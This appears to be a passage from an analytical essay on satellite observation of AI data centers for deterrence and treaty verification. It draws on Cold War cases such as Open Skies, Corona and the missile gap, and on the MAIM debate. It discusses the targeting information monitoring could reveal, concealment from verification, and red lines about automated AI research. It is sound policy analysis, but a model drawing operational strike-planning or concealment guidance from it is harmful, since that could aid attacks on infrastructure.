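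The model makes the simplifying assumption that A's monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never raises a false alarm. This fits data centers poorly, because some methods of monitoring them, such as Kimpson and colleagues' method for detecting training runs, can raise false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change the results much, but that a high rate would make agreements harder to sustain, because a state could be punished even if it complied.

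### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration and are not from Coe and Vaynman. Suppose a state would gain 30 by secretly exceeding a limit on AI data centers, but would lose 20 if its rival caught it. If p is the chance of detection, the expected value of cheating is:

30 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 30 − 50p

Cheating has a negative expected value if p is above 60%. In general, monitoring deters cheating if:

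Chance of detection > gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A harsher penalty reduces the monitoring needed. If the penalty were 70 instead of 20, a detection chance above 30% would be enough.

Now suppose the agreement saves each state 10, and one state has data centers worth 100. Without monitoring, a strike on them would have a 50% chance of success. The table shows how the agreement affects that state if monitoring raises this chance.

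| Chance that a strike succeeds | Extra expected loss | Saving from agreement | Net result for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% to 55% | 5 | 10 | Gain of 5 |
| Rises from 50% to 70% | 20 | 10 | Loss of 10 |

The table assumes that a strike is certain. If the owner put the chance of a strike at only one in four, its expected loss from an increase to 70% would be 5, and it might accept the agreement after all.

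However, monitoring can make the strike itself more likely. Suppose that destroying the data centers is worth 100 to the attacker, and that it would lose 55 from retaliation and other consequences. With a 50% chance of success, it expects to lose 5 by striking. At 55% it breaks even, so it would rather keep the agreement and save 10. At 70% it expects to gain 15 by striking, which is more than the agreement is worth to it. An owner who foresaw this would refuse the monitoring.

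Real governments do not know these numbers and have to argue about them. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Both figures reflected political judgments about how much uncertainty was acceptable, not technical calculations. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

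### What monitoring adds at a known site

Since rivals already know the location and layout of a campus like Abilene, its owner gives up little security by allowing another satellite image of it. The trade-off between reassurance and security is more serious for information rivals lack, such as the position of air defenses, the equipment a particular hall cannot run without, the stock of spare transformers, and the location of backup sites.

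In the example above, a power meter might raise a strike's chance of success from 50% to 55%, while engineers who toured the halls might learn enough to raise it to 70%. A meter that reported only whether it had detected training would reveal even less. It would resemble the sensor at the INF missile factory, which checked for a violation without exposing everything else.

A treaty partner trying to account for every chip needs a complete list of sites, but an owner may be relying on a covert backup site to survive an attack. Declaring that site could raise a strike's chance of success from almost zero to 50%. Schelling's conflict between inspection and concealment would therefore apply to a state's hidden backup sites even if everyone could see its main campuses.

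Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to monitoring large training runs. Records of chips, networks and workloads could reveal how fast a country can mobilize its computing, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. Better analysis would help detect cheating, but it would also let a rival infer more secrets from the same records. A state that feared this might provide less data, which would leave its rival less certain and lead the rival to demand more access. Daley argues that better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

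This danger applies mainly to records that states have to hand over. Coe and Vaynman note that better remote sensors can help if they make inspections unnecessary. They also suggest a neutral monitor that would report only whether a state had complied, but each state would have to trust that its rival had not infiltrated the monitor, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq.

### When civilian and military uses look alike

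The same AI data center can serve businesses, scientists and armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine how two features of such dual-use technology affect arms control: how easily an outsider can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. If the uses look alike, monitors need more access, and if the technology is also widespread, that access is likely to expose more unrelated secrets.

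Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies in this way, some of which changed category over time.

| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Best prospects for agreement, as with long-range missiles from the 1970s | Agreements with limited inspections or none, as with warships |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Agreements with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear technology | Almost no effective agreements, as with drones and cyber weapons |

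A technology can become easier to monitor, as long-range missiles did. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities. By the early 1970s, missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known launch sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the "dead zone," their category for technologies with the worst prospects for arms control. They expect any sign of military use to be hidden in software, and states to refuse access to that software because the same technology will be used throughout their armed forces and economies. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, although a rival would then detect a violation only after the harm was done.

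Their conclusion is less convincing for data centers than for software. The 24 technologies are all weapons or vehicles for weapons. Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors, as well as means of production, and a data center is more like these. It is also a large, fixed installation, somewhat like a nuclear plant. In 1967 an American official observed that the United States could often locate nuclear facilities on its own but usually needed inspections to learn what went on inside, and the same is true of AI campuses.

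The argument also assumes that a treaty has to separate military uses from civilian ones, but a treaty that limited all training runs above a certain size would not have to. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option between the world wars, when the great powers could have made mechanized armies easier to monitor by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, civilian and military. Such a ban would have harmed the civilian economy. A limit on all large training runs would likewise restrict commercial AI and medical research, so governments would have to consider the danger serious enough to justify it.

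Vaynman and Volpe warn that an adversary can use inspections of civilian factories to plan targets, because it learns which factories could produce weapons in wartime. Similarly, an attacker with evidence that a particular campus runs military work would know which of several similar campuses to hit first.

### Better sensors and hidden forces

States have traditionally protected their nuclear weapons by putting them in hardened shelters or hiding them. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that more accurate weapons have undermined hardening and better remote sensing has undermined concealment. A disarming first strike, which many strategists had considered impossible, may therefore be growing more feasible.

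Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for thinking that American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable. Submarines that survived an attack could retaliate for a strike on American data centers even if every data center was visible from orbit.

Most large data centers are neither hardened nor hidden, so better sensors take less protection away from them than from mobile missiles. Sensors could matter more for covert and backup sites. They could also make strikes on known campuses more effective by showing which equipment is running, but the strikes would be no safer for the attacker, because the owner's armed forces would be intact. In Lieber and Press's argument, by contrast, better sensors threaten the forces that would retaliate.

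An attacker also needs less success against data centers. A first strike on a nuclear arsenal has to destroy nearly all of it, because a few surviving missiles could kill millions of people. Destroying half of a rival's AI capacity could still delay its program, and the surviving half could not launch a strike in return. A strike with only a moderate chance of success might therefore tempt a government that would never attempt such a strike on nuclear forces.

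Owners can respond by choosing what to show. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state will already have revealed any information that helps it, but they cite work by Lindsey and by Slantchev on why a state may hide a strength even at the risk of war, since an opponent who learns of it can prepare for it. Green and Long (2020) examine this choice between concealing and revealing military capabilities. Revealing a capability can deter a rival, but it can also reduce the capability's value in wartime.

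This reasoning assumes that the owner can choose what to reveal, but the owner of a large campus can't hide the buildings. The owner can still choose whether to disclose its air defenses, the chips inside or the existence of a backup site. A government might announce a backup site to persuade rivals that destroying the main campus would achieve little. But rivals might not believe the announcement without proof, and showing them the site would make it a target as well.

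## What Open Skies and reconnaissance satellites did in practice

The United States and the Soviet Union began arguing in 1955 over whether aerial photographs would reassure them or help them attack each other. Over the next few decades, the photographs gave both countries some reassurance and some help in planning attacks.

### Eisenhower's offer

Eisenhower presented his Open Skies proposal at a summit in Geneva on July 21, 1955. Each country could fly over the other, take as many pictures as it liked, and study them at home. The two would also exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, he described the proposal as only a first step toward wider inspection and admitted that the United States knew of no inspection method that could confirm the elimination of nuclear weapons.

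Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, gave his answer at the buffet afterward. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador to Moscow, described it as "100 percent negative" in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955). Khrushchev said the flights would only help both sides' intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had, while leaving armaments as they were.

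Eisenhower told Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defense minister, that Zhukov would surely have given many rubles during the war for good aerial photographs of enemy positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower replied that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides.

Khrushchev also had a reason for refusing that he could not give the Americans. In *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*, his son Sergei recalls that his father feared that letting the West see the Soviet Union's weakness would invite a nuclear attack. His negotiating partners instead suspected that he was hiding something very dangerous. This is a son's recollection from long afterward, but it fits Khrushchev's later habit of exaggerating his missile force. The fear Sergei describes is an early example of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman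 describe.

### Guessing at bombers and missiles

Without the flights, American analysts had to rely heavily on what the Soviet government chose to display. Eight days before Eisenhower's speech, American attachés had counted 28 Bison bombers at an air show in Moscow. The US Air Force assumed that about twice as many existed, and the 1956 intelligence estimate predicted that within four or five years the Soviet Union would have 500 bombers able to reach the United States.

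Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reprints an account of this episode by the journalist Fred Kaplan. CIA economists noticed that the tail numbers on the Bisons ran from 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and so on, but never 15 to 19. They concluded that the factory was building planes in batches of five, rather than the ten the Air Force had assumed. Some analysts later suspected that the same planes had circled the air show twice, but nobody has confirmed this.

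In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That November, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash program. Kaplan writes that no solid evidence supported this figure and that the Air Force had essentially kept the old number and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs."

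This supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap. Khrushchev encouraged this belief by announcing that his country was mass-producing the missiles. The Air Force had a reason to believe him because it wanted a larger missile force of its own. When the missiles did not appear, officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, argued that the Soviets had hidden the missiles in barns and medieval monasteries.

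*The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes how Sputnik raised fears that led the United States to send 105 medium-range missiles to Britain, Italy and Turkey to reassure its allies. The deployment later contributed to the Cuban crisis.

The United States had meanwhile started taking photographs without permission. Between July 1956 and May 1960, its high-altitude U-2 planes flew 24 missions over Soviet territory. They photographed the main missile test centers, but not most of the areas where the Soviets might have deployed ICBMs. At first Khrushchev worried that such a plane could carry an atomic bomb, but his aircraft designers assured him that it could lift little more than a camera. On May 1, 1960, a Soviet missile shot down a U-2, and the resulting quarrel wrecked a summit in Paris two weeks later.

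### What Corona changed

Corona, the first American photographic satellite program, returned its exposed film to Earth in capsules. Its first successful mission, in August 1960, produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined, though the images were much less sharp.

To show that the Soviets did not have a large missile force, analysts had to examine every place where a launch site might be. They narrowed the search by assuming that the Soviets could move such bulky missiles only by rail. Photographs from June and July 1961 revealed two ICBM complexes, and many other suspected sites turned out to contain no missiles.

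The estimates fell quickly. The September figures in the table come from *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), which the State Department later published, and the earlier ones come from Bird and Bird. The 1960 figures count missiles, while the later ones count launchers.

| Date of estimate | Main estimate for 1961 | Air Force estimate for 1961 | Main estimate for mid-1963 | Air Force estimate for mid-1963 |
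|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | Between 50 and 200 | About 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | At least 120 | 150 to 300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 | About 50 | 75 to 125 | About 250 |

The Soviet Union had only four ICBMs in 1961, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower and the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The September estimate was higher than that, but the Air Force rejected it as too low.

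Evidence against a Soviet lead in missiles also came from sources other than Corona. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, reported in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev's missile program was mostly a bluff. A CIA history in Bird and Bird's collection says that his reports supported the case for a small Soviet force but were not enough to settle the matter alone. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, recalled in a WGBH interview that he and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had decided by February or March 1961 that the gap was in America's favor. Corona's photographs that summer gave the intelligence agencies a much firmer basis for that conclusion.

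American analysts reached their September 1961 conclusion after obtaining good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Because they had searched that ground and found few missiles, they had reason to think there were few in the other half. Epoch AI's coverage of 46% of the world's AI computing capacity is instead a share of chips known to have been delivered, so the remaining 54% certainly exists somewhere.

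### How far the pictures reassured Washington

The new count made a surprise attack look much less likely. In September 1961 a panel of outside experts concluded that the Soviets had at most 25 working launch pads, too few for an adequate first strike. The columnist Joseph Alsop, who had helped spread alarm about the missile gap, leaked the new estimate four days after it was issued. He explained that the old maximum of about 200 missiles had been just enough for Moscow to consider a surprise attack, but the new maximum of well under 50 was not.

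The news was less comforting for Europe. The photographs supported earlier estimates that 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles were already operational, most of them within range of NATO countries. American analysts also found that these missiles stood at fixed sites, although they had expected mobile units.

Even a correct count gave little evidence of Soviet intentions. In *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor* (1961), General Charles Cabell warned the White House not to expect conclusive evidence of an attack from military activity, except perhaps late in a crisis. Most preparations for an attack would look the same as preparations to deter or resist one.

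The pictures also did not reveal what the Soviets planned to build in later years. The United States went on to build 1,054 ICBMs. McNamara said in a 1967 speech that it would not have needed such a large nuclear arsenal if it had known more about those plans. President Lyndon Johnson still said privately that year that space photography alone had been worth ten times the cost of the space program, because it had shown that earlier guesses about Soviet missiles were far too high.

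A government can get some warning of the AI data centers a rival is building from photographs of cleared ground, but it would still have to guess what campuses the rival plans for later years.

### The same knowledge used for targeting

American officials were also considering how to exploit the Soviet weakness. On September 5, 1961, during a crisis over access to West Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen completed a study of a limited nuclear first strike on the few Soviet ICBMs. Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, explains that Kaysen was alarmed by the existing war plan, which called for thousands of nuclear weapons. He wanted the president to have a less catastrophic option if the crisis turned violent.

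President John F. Kennedy asked his military advisers whether such a strike was feasible. On September 20 General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, told Kennedy he doubted the low count of Soviet missiles. Power also recommended that, if general nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the key Soviet nuclear targets. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Lyman Lemnitzer, tacitly rejected Kaysen's limited version, and Kennedy looked for a way to avoid war.

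The documents Burr describes do not mention Corona, so its role in the study is an inference. The inference is fairly strong, because a plan to destroy a handful of launchers depends on knowing their number and locations. The September estimate also described the sites as "soft," meaning they had little protection against a nuclear explosion.

Khrushchev's fear in 1955 had some basis. When American officials learned how weak his missile force was, at least a few of them studied a strike on it. But the United States did not attack, and the Soviet Union still had bombers, submarines and several hundred missiles that could reach Western Europe.

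Washington then told Moscow what it had learned. On October 21, 1961, in a speech approved by Kennedy, Gilpatric said the United States could see past the Iron Curtain well enough that it didn't have to believe the Kremlin's boasts. He gave no count of Soviet missiles but described American nuclear forces at length. In a 1986 interview (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting), he said one aim was to influence the Soviet Union over Berlin. The speech cannot explain why Khrushchev dropped his Berlin deadline, because he had done so four days earlier.

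It may have had a worse effect the following year, when Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, which put the United States within their range. He wrote in his memoirs that he wanted to protect Cuba and also to equalize the balance of power. He had always known his ICBM force was small, but he could no longer expect to bluff Washington about it. That gave him a stronger motive to correct the imbalance quickly, although his concern for Cuba makes it hard to say how much this motive mattered. An American U-2 photographed the sites in October 1962, before all the missiles were ready, which gave Kennedy time to demand their removal.

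If observation showed that a country was far behind in AI, its rival might relax. The weaker country, though, might rush to catch up or try to offset its weakness another way.

### Protecting the satellites

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements that depended on satellites for verification, since neither provided for on-site inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against missiles. The Interim Agreement froze ICBM launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and also limited missiles on submarines.

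Both contained the same rules on observation. Each country would use satellites and other national technical means to check the other's compliance. Each promised not to interfere with the other's technical means, and not to deliberately conceal things in ways that would impede verification. The rules protected overhead photography, which the governments had once treated as espionage.

The ban on concealment did not require either country to change its existing methods of construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul. A country could keep the roof on a factory, for example, but could not put up a new cover to hide a missile silo.

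The two countries soon disagreed over what concealment was allowed. From 1973 the United States placed large shelters over Minuteman missile silos while modifying them. It said the shelters protected the work from the weather, but the Soviet Union complained that they blocked the view from above. The United States halved their size in 1977. In 1974 it had made its own complaint about growing Soviet concealment, which appeared to have stopped spreading by early 1975. Both governments raised these complaints in a private commission they had set up for the purpose, and neither withdrew from the agreements over them.

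Concealment of electronic data was harder to restrict. Missiles transmit measurements of their performance during test flights, and the Soviet Union encrypted more and more of these signals. The SALT II treaty of 1979 banned encryption only when it impeded verification, so the two sides could still argue about which measurements verification required. The US Senate never ratified the treaty, and the United States later accused the Soviet Union of breaking this rule. Data centers raise a similar problem because encrypting data is normal commercial practice, so it would not stand out the way covering the chillers would.

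### How Open Skies flights worked

The 1992 Treaty on Open Skies revived Eisenhower's idea and extended it to Canada, the United States, Russia and most of Europe. It came into force in 2002 and eventually had 34 parties. By late 2019 they had carried out more than 1,500 flights.

The Open Skies Treaty opened each member country's entire territory to unarmed observation aircraft. According to the Congressional Research Service (2016), a host country could restrict a flight for safety reasons but could not keep it away from a military base.

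Each country had to accept a quota of flights every year. Spain, for example, had to accept four, with no more than two by any one country, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The quota for the United States was 42, according to the encyclopedia entry *Treaty on Open Skies*, but in 2005 Russia and Belarus, which shared a quota, requested the only two flights over the country.

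The visiting country gave 72 hours' notice of a flight and, according to The Moscow Times (2020), 24 hours' notice of the route. The notice was too short for the host to move a large installation, but long enough to put a small object indoors. The visitors had to finish the flight within 96 hours of arriving. Representatives of the host flew on the aircraft and could inspect it beforehand to make sure it carried only permitted sensors.

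The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* lists the permitted sensors as optical cameras, video cameras, infrared scanners and radar, all of which had to use technology available to every party. The treaty capped the resolution of optical images at 30 centimeters, about the level at which Epoch AI can count small chiller fans. It allowed infrared images at 50 centimeters, seven times finer than HotSat-1's best resolution. An Open Skies aircraft could therefore have collected quite good information about a data center.

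Under the Open Skies Treaty, the observing and observed countries both received copies of the images, and any other member country could buy them. BITS (2019), a research center in Berlin, points out that the images were largely accepted as authentic because they were shared this way. A government that shows a picture from its own secret satellite has to persuade others that the picture is genuine, and may reveal how good the satellite is.

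Sharing mattered most to smaller countries. Many had no reconnaissance satellites and would otherwise have depended on what an ally chose to show them. Under the treaty they could fly their own missions, join another country's or buy the pictures. The flights could also show political support. In December 2018, after Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, an American aircraft with observers from several allied countries flew over Ukraine at Ukraine's request.

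### Why the United States and Russia left

The United States announced in May 2020 that it would withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty, and left that November. It accused Russia of breaking the treaty by restricting flights over Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and near Russia's border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. Russia denied that its restrictions broke the treaty and complained about American limits on flights over Hawaii and Alaska.

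Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also said that Russia appeared to be using Open Skies images to support a new doctrine of attacking critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with precise conventional weapons. This accusation bears directly on data centers. Vincent Stewart, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, had raised a similar concern in 2016, when he told Congress that Russia's planned digital cameras would help it collect basic intelligence on infrastructure, bases and ports.

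Supporters of the treaty replied that Russia could get much the same information elsewhere. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that commercial satellite images were available at a resolution of 25 centimeters, sharper than the treaty allowed from its flights. The United States also received a copy of every Russian picture, so it knew what Russia had photographed.

The accusation was plausible, because a photograph of a power station can help an attacker regardless of why it was taken. But the US government published no evidence that the flights had given Russia targets it could not otherwise have found. The flights may have been more useful to Russia than to the United States, which had better satellites. Aircraft can also fly beneath clouds that block a satellite's view. Even so, the flights probably added little danger for large fixed installations, which any country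 could photograph repeatedly from orbit.

After the United States withdrew, Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass images of its territory to Washington. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left in December 2021. The other countries stayed in the treaty, but it no longer covered the two largest nuclear powers. The dispute illustrates a weakness of sharing images among many countries. The United States had left, but its allies still had the right to photograph Russian bases and could pass the images on.

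Russia invaded Ukraine about ten weeks after it left the Open Skies Treaty. Commercial satellites had photographed its troops gathering near the border for months, so the buildup was visible even without Open Skies flights over Russia.

### Do satellites prevent wars?

*Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) examined whether countries with reconnaissance satellites had fewer militarized disputes with many casualties. It compared pairs of countries from 1950 to 2010 in which the potential attacker, its potential target, both or neither had such satellites.

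Pairs were significantly less likely to have a serious dispute if either country had reconnaissance satellites. The association was strongest when both did.

Early and Gartzke studied satellites because, unlike most spying, satellites remain useful even when the target knows about them. A government that expects its rival to see its army massing has less hope of a successful surprise attack. A weapon that favors one country, by contrast, often has little visible effect on how many wars occur, because the country's rival expects to lose and makes concessions instead.

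The comparison does not establish that satellites caused the difference. The first three countries to operate them, the United States, the Soviet Union and China, already had nuclear weapons, which alone may have discouraged serious fighting. Later owners were mostly rich or had powerful allies. The spread of satellites also coincided with other changes, including the end of the Cold War. Statistical adjustments can help, but with so few early owners, it is hard to separate the effect of satellites from everything else those countries had in common.

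Some biases may instead make the effect look smaller than it is. Countries with satellites tend to have armed forces that can fight far from home, which gives them more opportunities for war. Many countries without satellites could also see an ally's pictures, so the groups being compared were less different than they appear.

In an article for Good Authority, Early and Gartzke applied their argument to Ukraine. They reasoned that Russia could use unmarked soldiers for a limited operation, as it had in 2014, but could not secretly prepare a large invasion. They were right, and satellites removed much of the surprise, but Russia still had its reasons for attacking and invaded anyway.

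The finding is weaker evidence about attacks on data centers because a missile or drone can be ready to launch with few visible preparations, whereas an invading army takes weeks to assemble where satellites can see it. A strike on a data center might also kill too few people to be included in a study of high-casualty disputes, even if it destroyed billions of dollars' worth of chips. Satellites could therefore make major wars less likely without making such strikes less likely.

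### When more information makes a dispute worse

Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord were more pessimistic. Their study of international crises, *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999), found that openness sometimes made a crisis worse. An open society produces many conflicting statements, and a rival may notice the threats more readily than the quieter signals that the government wants a settlement. Observers also tend to pick out information that confirms what they already believe.

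Their subject was mostly political openness, not photography, but collecting physical evidence can cause similar trouble. In the early 1980s Soviet intelligence told its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. Officers in London were to watch for unusual numbers of lit windows in government buildings at night. Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet officer secretly working for Britain, said that because Moscow expected alarming reports, officers sent them without believing them. When NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in November 1983, in an exercise called Able Archer, the Soviet Union put some aircraft on alert. Historians disagree about how close this came to war.

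Lit windows resemble the parked cars and turning fans that analysts use to judge whether a data center is running. A sudden rise in activity might mean a company has started a large training run, or only that it has finished installing equipment. An analyst who already expects a rival to race ahead is more likely to assume it is a training run.

### Counting launchers and counting chips

The Cold War agreements were easier to verify partly because negotiators chose to limit things that satellites could count. The Interim Agreement limited launchers and submarines, which are large and distinctively shaped, but not warheads. Both countries were learning to put several warheads on one missile, so two identical silos could soon hold very different numbers of them, much as two identical buildings at Google's Omaha site could hold very different amounts of computing capacity.

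SALT II dealt with this by using a counting rule. If either country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. A similar rule could assume that every AI data center contained the best chips available to its owner. The rule would be simple to apply but would greatly overstate the capacity of older buildings, so their owners might want inspections to prove the real capacity was lower.

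Open Skies was also valuable partly because it required consent. A government that let a rival's aircraft fly over its bases showed that it was willing to be checked, and when it refused, as in Kaliningrad, the other members learned where it was unwilling. Satellites photograph AI campuses without needing their owners' consent, so the images show the same buildings an overflight would, but not whether the owners are willing to cooperate.

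Access to images is also less equal than it was under Open Skies, when both countries had the same image and could argue about what it showed. A rich government can now combine commercial images with those from its own secret satellites, while a poorer one may have to rely on whatever companies will sell it. During the 2026 war with Iran, some companies restricted access to their images of the Middle East.

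Governments have also lost much of their control over when this information becomes public. *Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos, 2021) describes how commercial satellites let private organizations disclose things that only governments could once reveal. In 1961 Kennedy could decide when to let Khrushchev know that the United States knew how small the Soviet missile force was. If a leading AI campus stopped expanding or lost its power supply today, a research group might publish satellite images of it before either government had decided how to respond.

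## The debate over observing AI data centers for deterrence and treaties

A government that wants to restrain a rival's AI program can threaten to sabotage it or try to negotiate limits with the rival. Both approaches require some knowledge of what the rival is doing, so proposals for both use the visibility of data centers. Much of the debate is about how little a government could safely conclude from observing them.

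### Exposed enough to threaten, open enough to reassure

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes the best-known plan for deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The plan concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that built and controlled a superintelligence might be able to dominate every other country. If the country lost control of it, everyone could be in danger. Rivals would have a reason to stop the project in either case, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start.

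The plan includes a series of increasingly severe attacks. The first two columns below summarize them, and the third adds what an attacker would need to know.

| Step | Examples | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, spying on staff | Who works on the project |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, quietly spoiling a training run | Which computers run the project and how to get into them |
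| Open cyberattack | Disabling cooling or a nearby power plant | Which control systems the site depends on |
| Physical attack | Striking a data center or its power plant | Location and layout |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centers, threatening other assets | Locations of many sites |

Satellite images help most with physical attacks, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary. The images are little help to spies and hackers beyond showing them where to start.

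Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only if data centers stay vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no current defense can protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Burying one could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and rivals could sabotage the work in the meantime. The group wants governments to agree not to fortify large AI sites, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to each other's missiles.

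They also want rivals to be able to tell a data center used in a bid for dominance from one that only runs consumer services. A government that could credibly threaten sabotage would have leverage to demand inspections, and a rival that passed them would be safer from attack. They compare this mutual observation to the Open Skies Treaty. Eventually, an AI system might inspect code on site and report only whether the owner had followed the rules.

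Visibility would thus serve both threat and reassurance, but these aims can conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centers far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians. But fewer expected deaths would remove one reason not to attack, which makes the threat of sabotage more believable. That suits MAIM, but it may not suit an owner who simply wants to avoid being attacked.

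### Capacity is a poor guide to progress

Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) questions whether rivals could see enough of each other's AI progress for deterrence to work. His main objection is that chips and data centers are unreliable signs of progress, because better algorithms, model designs and use of data also matter. He gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that surprised senior American officials.

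*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts DeepSeek-R1's training at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Stargate Abilene could do that much computation in about an hour and a half at the efficiency Parshall assumed for covert sites. A government that watched only the largest campuses would therefore have had little warning of the model.

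Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, the same chips could therefore do what would originally have taken nine times as many, though the campus might look the same.

Arnold describes two mistakes that could follow. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage its AI program, when China was only preparing a national cloud service. Or American intelligence might miss an important new model design and fail to act. Sharper images would prevent neither mistake, because they would correctly show a large increase in capacity in the first case, and there might be nothing new to photograph in the second.

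Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think governments would do better to add clear warnings and inspections than to leave the competition unmanaged, since intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks against it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would remove the danger. It is less convincing as a defense of threats of sabotage, because a government that has promised to sabotage certain projects is under more pressure to act on a guess.

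Arnold also fears that each side might attack because it expects the other to attack first. This is Schelling's fear of surprise attack, which is weaker for data centers because destroying a rival's would not protect one's own. A side has a stronger reason to attack if it believes its rival is about to gain a permanent advantage, because waiting for better evidence then seems risky.

How much gaps in observation matter depends on how fast the last stages of AI development would go. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff lasting "minutes, hours, or days." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years, long enough for rivals to intervene. Commercial satellites can photograph a site every day, so the time between pictures would hardly matter over several months, but the outside of the building might not change during that time.

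Spies could learn much more than analysts can from images of roofs and chillers, but Arnold points out that information about a rival's progress can also help the spying country catch up. That would give the rival a reason to treat espionage as an attack. The images carry almost no such risk.

### Finding a red line that rivals can check

A threat of sabotage also needs a red line, the point at which the threatening government would act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting it at an "intelligence recursion," in which a large fleet of AI systems develops the next generation of AI without human researchers.

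In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that outsiders could not monitor this line, and that MAIM therefore gives governments no usable signal for when to strike. MIRI does not object to force in principle. The essay opens by recalling that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, called in 2023 for governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

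Part of his reasoning is that AI research is being automated gradually. AI systems already write most of the code at leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. A developer could keep handing over a little more of the work without ever taking a step large enough to justify an attack. A foreign government would be trying to judge this progress and the abilities of new models from a distance. Even developers struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, and later improvements can add abilities it lacked when its training ended.

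Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, expects superintelligence to leave no physical trace comparable to that of a nuclear test, and thinks that governments might recognize it only gradually. After the first Soviet test in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive debris, yet some senior American officials refused to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb until they saw more evidence. Rehman suggests that a government that could not tell whether a rival was ahead in AI might race harder, but might also hesitate to strike.

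The possible red lines differ greatly in how much an outsider could see.

| Red line | Evidence needed | Visible from orbit? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | What the AI systems are working on, and how much people direct them | No |
| Dangerous abilities, such as expert-level virology | Tests of the model | No |
| A training run above a set size | Records or measurements from the site | No |
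| Large concentrations of chips | Size and power of data centers, and the type of chip | Partly |
| New advanced chip factories | Construction, equipment purchases and output | Partly |

Automated research is particularly hard to check because it would mostly involve running finished models, as a data center does when it serves customers. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work.

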